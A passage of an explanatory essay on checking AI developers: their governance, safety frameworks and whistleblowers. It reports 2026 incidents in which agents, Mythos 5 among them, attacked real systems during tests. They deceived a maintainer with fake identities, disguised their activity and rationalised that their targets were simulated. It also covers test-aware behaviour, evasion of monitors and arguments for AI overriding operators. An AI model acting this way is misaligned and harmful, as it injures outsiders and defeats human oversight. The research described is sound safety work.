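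In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise specific enough to check, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. According to people who spoke to Fortune magazine, the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

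Developers have also changed the rules they wrote for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. An internal group of experts recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

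From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. In February 2026, a new version dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally, because Anthropic's leaders doubted that a pause would help anyone while competitors continued.

Revising such rules can be sensible, since companies wrote most of them before the dangers had appeared. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again after a series of incidents with its own models, this time adding requirements. But the company still decides what to change each time. A rule that a company may relax when its rivals behave recklessly is weakest during a race, when the public most needs protection.

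The law has begun to make these documents harder to abandon. Under SB 53, California can penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and a developer that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. California can therefore hold OpenAI to promises that were once voluntary, although the company can still revise them.

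### Dismissing a chief executive

OpenAI once had an unusually strong internal check. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board stayed in control. OpenAI told investors that its mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

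On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft, which had invested around $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats.

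The directors had the legal power that Madison wanted each branch of government to have, but the people they were trying to restrain could take most of the company's value elsewhere. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many also admired Altman, and the board had told them little that might have changed their minds.

The evidence doesn't establish that the episode was a victory of profit over safety, although it is often described that way. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not concerns about the safety of products or the pace of development. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors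 who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Both had a stake in defending their decision to dismiss Altman, but few people knew more about how the board's oversight had worked.

### What the attorneys general required

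In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the restructuring. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October, on several conditions.

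The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also directors of the company. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

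These conditions fix one fault that the 2023 crisis exposed. The old board's main sanction was to dismiss the chief executive, much like an enforcement pyramid without its lower levels. A committee that can delay one model has a milder sanction, which staff are less likely to revolt over. Outside officials can also enforce the arrangement.

The conditions also allow most directors to serve on the boards of both the OpenAI foundation and the company, so that they oversee their own decisions. The foundation received about 26% of the company's shares and needs them for its charitable work, but they lose value if the foundation slows the company down. The attorneys general have no such stake, but their offices have little expertise in AI and would learn about most problems from OpenAI.

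### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to avoid financial conflicts of interest. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and over time a majority of them. The first five trustees came from fields such as global health, security policy and AI safety. Trustees choose their own successors.

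| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI since the restructuring | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks management | Nonprofit's directors | Foundation's directors and its safety committee | Trustees, through the directors they elect |
| Overseers' financial stake | Most directors had none | Foundation owns shares in the company | Trustees have none |
| Power over a release | Indirect, by dismissing the chief executive | Committee can halt it | Indirect, through the board |
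| Who can weaken the check | Staff and investors, in practice | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general | A large enough majority of shareholders |

The last row shows the main weakness of Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic says that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It explained this as a safeguard in case an experimental design went wrong, which is reasonable, since trustees can be incompetent too. It also gave the right to enforce the Trust to the company and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders, the same people the trustees may one day have to overrule.

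Anthropic could face a crisis like OpenAI's. If directors chosen by its trustees dismissed the chief executive, the staff could threaten to leave and investors could help them. No corporate charter can prevent that. A regulator would be harder to defeat this way, because its rules would also apply to whatever company the staff joined.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate governance structures are not enough to overcome them. The companies also know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little duty to share it. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the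 companies to account, but confidentiality agreements keep employees silent. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because much of what worried the signatories was legal.

They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, to let staff criticize openly, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

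The letter gave little evidence for its argument about incentives, but some had appeared the month before. The news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to cancel departing employees' vested shares unless they promised not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who organized the letter, had refused to make that promise, even though he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it. Even if Altman didn't know, the clause had served the company's interests for years, and OpenAI dropped it only after reporters found it.

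### Two resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to paddo, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also replied that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

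Amodei's answer may be public relations, or he may sincerely believe that stopping would only leave the field to less careful companies. Either way, Anthropic keeps developing AI, much as Hume's remark about groups would suggest. The presumption of self-interest may therefore predict a company's conduct fairly well even when it is wrong about the people who run it.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main criticism, from an essay in *The Atlantic*, that OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson thinks this approach guarantees periodic failures,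 and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants the rigour of a nuclear plant, where people don't wait for an accident to find design flaws. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

People who resign in public are not a fair sample of a company's staff. Satisfied employees stay, and so may some worried ones who have shares, families or hopes of changing things from inside. But the critics usually give up money and good jobs to speak, which makes them more credible. Robinson also knew better than most how OpenAI produced the documents that outsiders rely on.

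### When OpenAI held back

The strongest evidence against a cynical view of developers is what OpenAI did after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored, and it admitted to great cost and delays. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a new rule that staff must pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

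OpenAI paused again a month later, after an AI agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company admitted its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The ability to halt output was a sensible repair, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

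During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the tasks that users had authorized and the other testing whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

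These decisions were expensive. No law forced OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and its competitors kept working. Axios reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require one. A company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would have been tempted to release the model and fix it later.

Developers have been fairly open about some failures too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models compromised the company's own research systems and Hugging Face's. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organizations during tests. Some of these disclosures were hard to avoid, because a company that finds an intruder can announce it. OpenAI's disclosure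 of the September escape is better evidence of candour, since it is less clear that anyone outside the company would have noticed.

### Asking for oversight

OpenAI has repeatedly asked for outside oversight, which a purely self-interested developer would not be expected to do. In June 2026, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for annual outside audits, whistleblower protection, enforceable penalties and compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release. It argued that elected governments, not companies, should ultimately set the rules. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

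The details of the June proposal are more favorable to the company. Government evaluators could recommend changes but could not block a release. If they missed a deadline because they lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would hire their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. Whatever its motives, a large developer might prefer this arrangement to regulation by 50 states with real powers.

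Some of these terms are defensible. A deadline stops a slow office from holding up useful products indefinitely, and a single set of rules saves money. But OpenAI's proposal would leave OpenAI with the final decision about a release, which is the main concern of institutionalized distrust. Legislators can accept a developer's help in drafting a law and still ask who would benefit from each clause.

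OpenAI has since acknowledged competitive pressure more directly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which the company and its leaders argued that developers who hold back alone can fall behind competitors. They proposed thresholds that no developer should cross without showing that its safeguards work, but left open where the first threshold should lie and how to pass it. This pressure is a good reason to make any such threshold binding on every developer.

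### Why motives can stay unknown

OpenAI may have shelved its model because its managers were worried about people's safety. They may also have feared that an accident would help the bills in Congress pass, or that customers would leave a company whose agents ignored instructions. Probably all three motives mattered, to different degrees for different managers. Outsiders can't separate them because each was a reason to shelve the model.

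A developer's decision to shelve a flawed model reveals little about its motives when outsiders are watching closely, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or purely self-interested. A sincere developer would shelve a flawed model 90% of the time, and a self-interested one would do so 70% of the time if reporters and legislators were watching closely. Seeing the developer shelve a model should then raise the observer's estimate that it is sincere from 50% to only 56% (0.45 ÷ 0.80). If nobody had been watching and a self-interested developer would have shelved the model only 20% of the time, the same decision would raise the estimate to 82%.

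Close scrutiny therefore improves developers' conduct but makes that conduct weaker evidence of their character. A regulator can accept this, since she wants fewer dangerous releases and doesn't need to know why a company held one back. Under the knave principle, she should consider what would happen if the pressure eased, such as after an election or when a rival was about to overtake the company. In this example, a self-interested developer would then shelve only 20% of flawed models, and she could not have predicted this from its earlier behaviour.

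A developer that shelves dangerous models should still be checked less than one that never tests its models. In Hardin's calculation, inspection is worth less when a developer is more likely to catch its own dangerous models, and OpenAI did catch this one. The record supports a higher value of p, the probability of such a catch, for OpenAI than a cynic would assume. But it is too short and too mixed to justify the 98% or more that would make inspection pointless in the starting example.

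### What stays inside the company

Outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to publish, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. A developer has good reason to announce that it shelved a model, but little reason to announce that it released one that had failed a test. Suppose ten models fail, and the developer shelves one and releases nine. If it publishes only the decision to shelve, its public record looks the same as that of a developer that had one failure and handled it well. Even the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out through the *Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day.

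Companies' reports on their own promises have the same limitation. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI described its progress on commitments it had made at two international summits and said it remained committed to them. The update is a useful list of what OpenAI had done, but a company is unlikely to use such a document to disclose what it has left undone. Employees could supply the missing information, but those who try take risks. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though nobody has reported a link with Robinson's departure. Companies do need to protect their secrets, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company has another motive.

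OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, waiting periods and publication. These assessors could see failures that OpenAI doesn't make public, but OpenAI chose them and set up the pilot voluntarily. A law could give them the same access without an invitation, and require them to publish how many models failed a safety test and how many of those the company released.

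## Tests and incidents involving AI systems

Hume's knave principle assumes self-interest, but an AI system may have no interests. Applying the principle to AI means separating three claims: that the system has interests, that it behaves as if it had aims its users don't share, and that institutions should be safe if it does.

The knave principle depends only on the claim about institutions. A hospital can limit which records an AI system may open without deciding whether the system wants anything. In Hardin's calculation, 1 − p becomes the chance that the system will do serious harm, whether from a goal it acquired in training, a misread instruction or incompetence.

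If AI systems had interests, people might owe them something, and threats might work on them. How AI systems behave affects how much is worth spending on precautions, and several incidents in 2026 provided evidence about their behavior.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise for AI agents (models that work by themselves over many steps). Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet.

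*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several made-up identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

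UK AISI's own choices made the attack possible. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude the task had no legitimate solution. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

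That criticism of the test is fair, but the attack required both a careless set-up and a model that would exploit it. Mythos 5 also had internet access in the 34 runs where it took no unsanctioned action, and agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute adopted this rule, which applies the knave principle to software, after relying on a model's restraint.

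### Four incidents at Anthropic

In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, and in September it added a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

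Mythos 5 again behaved worst. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model ran long checks and wrongly concluded that it was working in a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking.

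| | What people got wrong | What the models did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UK test | Allowed open internet access without live monitoring designed for the test; set no rule against deceiving outsiders; made some tasks look unsolvable | Attacked and deceived real people to complete the task |
| Anthropic's incidents | Left the internet connected by mistake; didn't specify which systems were in scope | Explained away evidence that targets were real, or assumed permission to attack them |

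Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It changed its mind after an experiment in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw single results from the incident without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than the original, which had seen the same evidence and explained it away. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task, as well as to the configuration error.

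It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The UK test looks worse in this respect, because one agent disguised what it had done and left public messages that helped later agents reuse its accounts.

The incidents therefore support the claim about unshared aims only in a narrow sense. Mythos 5 was trying to finish its exercise and was willing to harm strangers to do it, much as a salesman might commit fraud to meet his target. Institutions have to guard against this kind of misconduct as well as against officials who steal for themselves.

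Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these incidents. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. The terms of such access matter. In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing.

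### Replaying the attack

Researchers can put a model back in the same situation repeatedly, with slightly different information, to see what it would have done, which is impossible with a human official. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave models a summary of the work Mythos 5 had done before it attacked the software project, and let them continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. Separately, they asked the models whether the attack would do harm.

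With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section stating that it must not attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In a comparison of seven models, six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a regulator who relied on interviewing Mythos 5 would have judged it far too favorably.

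Mythos 5 also argued badly. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could continue. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found that biased reasoning had not become more common during reinforcement learning, which counts somewhat against their explanation.

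### What improved in newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent stuck on a cybersecurity task could attack an uninvolved third party.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
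| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it saw were fabricated. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead with the attack.

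Anthropic's replication showed a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two newer models scored 1% or less in the UK scenarios. The rates evidently vary a lot with the scenario, so none is a good estimate of how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use.

The scores are even harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. It may attack people it would otherwise spare if it thinks they are simulated, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better than usual if it thinks its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. A pre-release version of the later Mythos 5.2 considered it in 96% of cases in a UK government test, according to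 UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, the testers will measure an attack rate of 1%. A model that attacks 1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score. In real use, where neither model suspected a test, the first would attack 20 times as often as the second.

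Some of the improvement may still be real. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its newer models on a separate evaluation, and found that more alignment training reduced such reasoning. Earlier, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed case of any of four models sabotaging safety research.

### Reasoning that overseers can read

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators depended on this text in all of these incidents. Human reviewers miss many of a machine's mistakes and can't read millions of transcripts, so developers commonly use another AI model to monitor an agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

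The reasoning that models write out is becoming less useful as evidence. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in *Loss of Oversight* to examine how such sources of evidence might erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes both changes in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they suspect a test, which would leave evaluators with less warning that a good score is unreliable.

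Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that review transcripts afterwards and found that they caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Asking models to report their own misbehaviour is no substitute for independent checks. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting themselves to AI and human monitors. The models used the tools in only about 16% of the cases that warranted a report, and never in the most serious ones. Putting more pressure on the models to use the tools produced more reports, but still none of serious misbehaviour.

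The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that makes a model's written reasoning more informative about its behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish measurements of how far overseers can rely on this reasoning, and that outsiders with deeper access run the same audit across companies. Without such measurements, a regulator might approve a monitoring system that no longer works on the newest models.

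### How a system differs from an official

An official who expects an inspection may behave better because she fears losing money or her job. An AI system has no salary, and nobody knows whether the prospect of a shutdown would deter it as dismissal deters a person. In the starting example, an inspection prevented 30% of the possible harm. If 20 percentage points of that came from deterrence and 10 from catching problems in time, the same inspection of something that can't be deterred would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, equal to the inspection's cost, instead of $150 million.

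Overseers therefore have to rely more on limiting what a system can do and stopping it quickly, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September. Fines can still deter the developer. Engineers can also retrain a model, which changes its behaviour directly instead of giving it a reason to behave. But penalizing a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning may teach it to stop revealing them.

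Copies of a model share its flaws. Among 1,000 officials who each have a 1% chance of being corrupt, about ten will be, and their colleagues may catch them. If 1,000 offices use copies of a model that has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of bad decision-makers is ten in both cases, but the worst case is far worse with copies. But investigators who find the flaw in one copy have found it in all of them, and the developer can repair them together.

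A copy of a model is a poor judge of the original because it may share the flaw it is supposed to detect. Anthropic's experiment with single results suggests that a copy can do better if it doesn't see the original's justifications, so an overseer could withhold the agent's reasoning from some monitors. But those monitors would lose information. UK AISI found that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Using different models from different developers, some with access to the reasoning and some without, should make it less likely that all the monitors fail together.

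Test scans hidden in a radiologist's queue give her a reason to take every scan seriously, but hidden tests could have the opposite effect on an AI agent. Mythos 5 used the possibility of a simulation as an excuse to attack real people, so a model that expects tests everywhere might treat a real person as part of one. Such suspicion also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. Developers would have to train agents to take the same care in tests and in real use before hidden tests could work as they do for radiologists.

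### When a system distrusts its operator

Maggetti wants "watchful trust" to run in both directions, so that AI systems can sometimes question or override the people who operate them. He defines distrust functionally, without claiming that the systems are conscious. A system distrusts an operator when it gives her input less weight, looks for confirmation elsewhere or refuses an order.

Maggetti develops the idea with two thought experiments. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Maggetti imagines an autonomous AI in Petrov's place that relies on its sensors and starts a retaliatory launch. In 1986 operators at Chernobyl disabled automatic shutdown circuits before a test that destroyed the reactor. In his version, an AI detects the danger but can only give advice, so the operators silence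 it.

He concludes that final authority should depend on which error would do more harm. Humans should keep a veto over a nuclear launch, with guaranteed time to think, because acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic. A safety system should be able to shut down a reactor against the operators' wishes, because missing a real danger would be worse than an unnecessary shutdown. Disabling that system would require at least two independent public officers and immediate notice to the regulator.

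The costs of the errors actually determine how much evidence should trigger action, which is a different matter from who should decide. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real danger and r the probability that the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile when

rM > (1 − r)F, or r > F/(F + M)

If an unnecessary shutdown costs $10 million and a reactor accident costs $100 billion, the reactor should shut down once the chance of an accident exceeds about 0.01%. If a mistaken launch is 1,000 times as bad as failing to retaliate, nobody should launch unless the attack is more than 99.9% certain. A person or a machine could apply either threshold. Maggetti's allocation of authority also depends on people judging missile warnings more reliably than the machine does, and on the machine being more reliable than operators who are under pressure to finish a test. Both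 assumptions are plausible in his two cases, but he designed the imaginary systems to fail in ways that support them. His plausibility check adds little, since he only asked three chatbots one short question about each case.

Maggetti recognizes that giving a machine authority to resist bad orders also makes it harder for people to correct the machine. He doubts that any arrangement can resolve this tension permanently, and leaves open whether regulators could adjust one as fast as the technology changes. Many real systems also risk both obeying bad orders and resisting correction.

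A shutdown that operates at a fixed pressure or temperature is much less dangerous than a general-purpose agent that decides for itself which orders to distrust, because engineers can test the shutdown in advance and it has no discretion. Mythos 5 dismissed up to 16 clarifications that stood in the way of its task, and an agent that reasoned this way could dismiss a legitimate order to stop just as easily. Someone outside the agent must therefore be able to overrule it. At Chernobyl, the operators had that power and were the ones who needed restraining, which is why Maggetti would require two independent officers instead of leaving the switch with the operators.

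## Surveys of what the public trusts and wants

In June 2026, 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, according to Gallup (2026). The figure was 27% for the presidency and 9% for Congress, which would have to pass any federal law to check those companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that trust fell from 30% to 20%.

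People in many other countries are more trusting. The largest study of the subject, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, adds surveys by the polling firm Ipsos and the Pew Research Center on trust in governments as regulators. The table combines these results.

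| Trust in | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies, to develop and use AI in the public's best interests | 47 countries, late 2024 to early 2025 | At least moderate confidence: 64% in advanced economies, 84% in emerging ones |
| The national government, to do the same | Same survey | 58% in advanced economies, 65% in emerging ones |
| The respondent's own government, to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | 30 countries, 23,216 adults, March and April 2025 | 54% overall, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore |
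| The EU, the United States and China, to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 25 countries, spring 2025 | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% |

These figures depend on the wording of the question and on who is sampled. In the same spring, 31% of Americans told Ipsos they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while 44% told Pew they trusted it to do so "effectively". Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in the Melbourne study, which used online questionnaires, were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

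### What people want

Americans who distrust Congress still want rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. (People could choose more than one.)

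Europeans gave similar answers earlier. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) reports a September 2023 survey of 2,864 people in Germany and Spain. About 62% of the Germans and 64% of the Spaniards supported "much stricter regulatory oversight" of the safety of commercial AI research. But the question included no trade-offs, which made it easier to agree.

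A conjoint experiment deals with this problem by making people choose between two invented options at a time, each with several features that vary at random. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, for example, Rozas and Pérez-Durán showed 1,200 people in Spain imaginary EU regulators that differed in who was represented on their boards and whether they had binding authority. If people choose agencies with binding authority more often, the researchers can attribute the difference to that feature because it was assigned at random.

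The largest such experiment on AI regulation is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either the government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals favouring safety 12 percentage points more often than those favouring innovation, roughly 56% to 44%.

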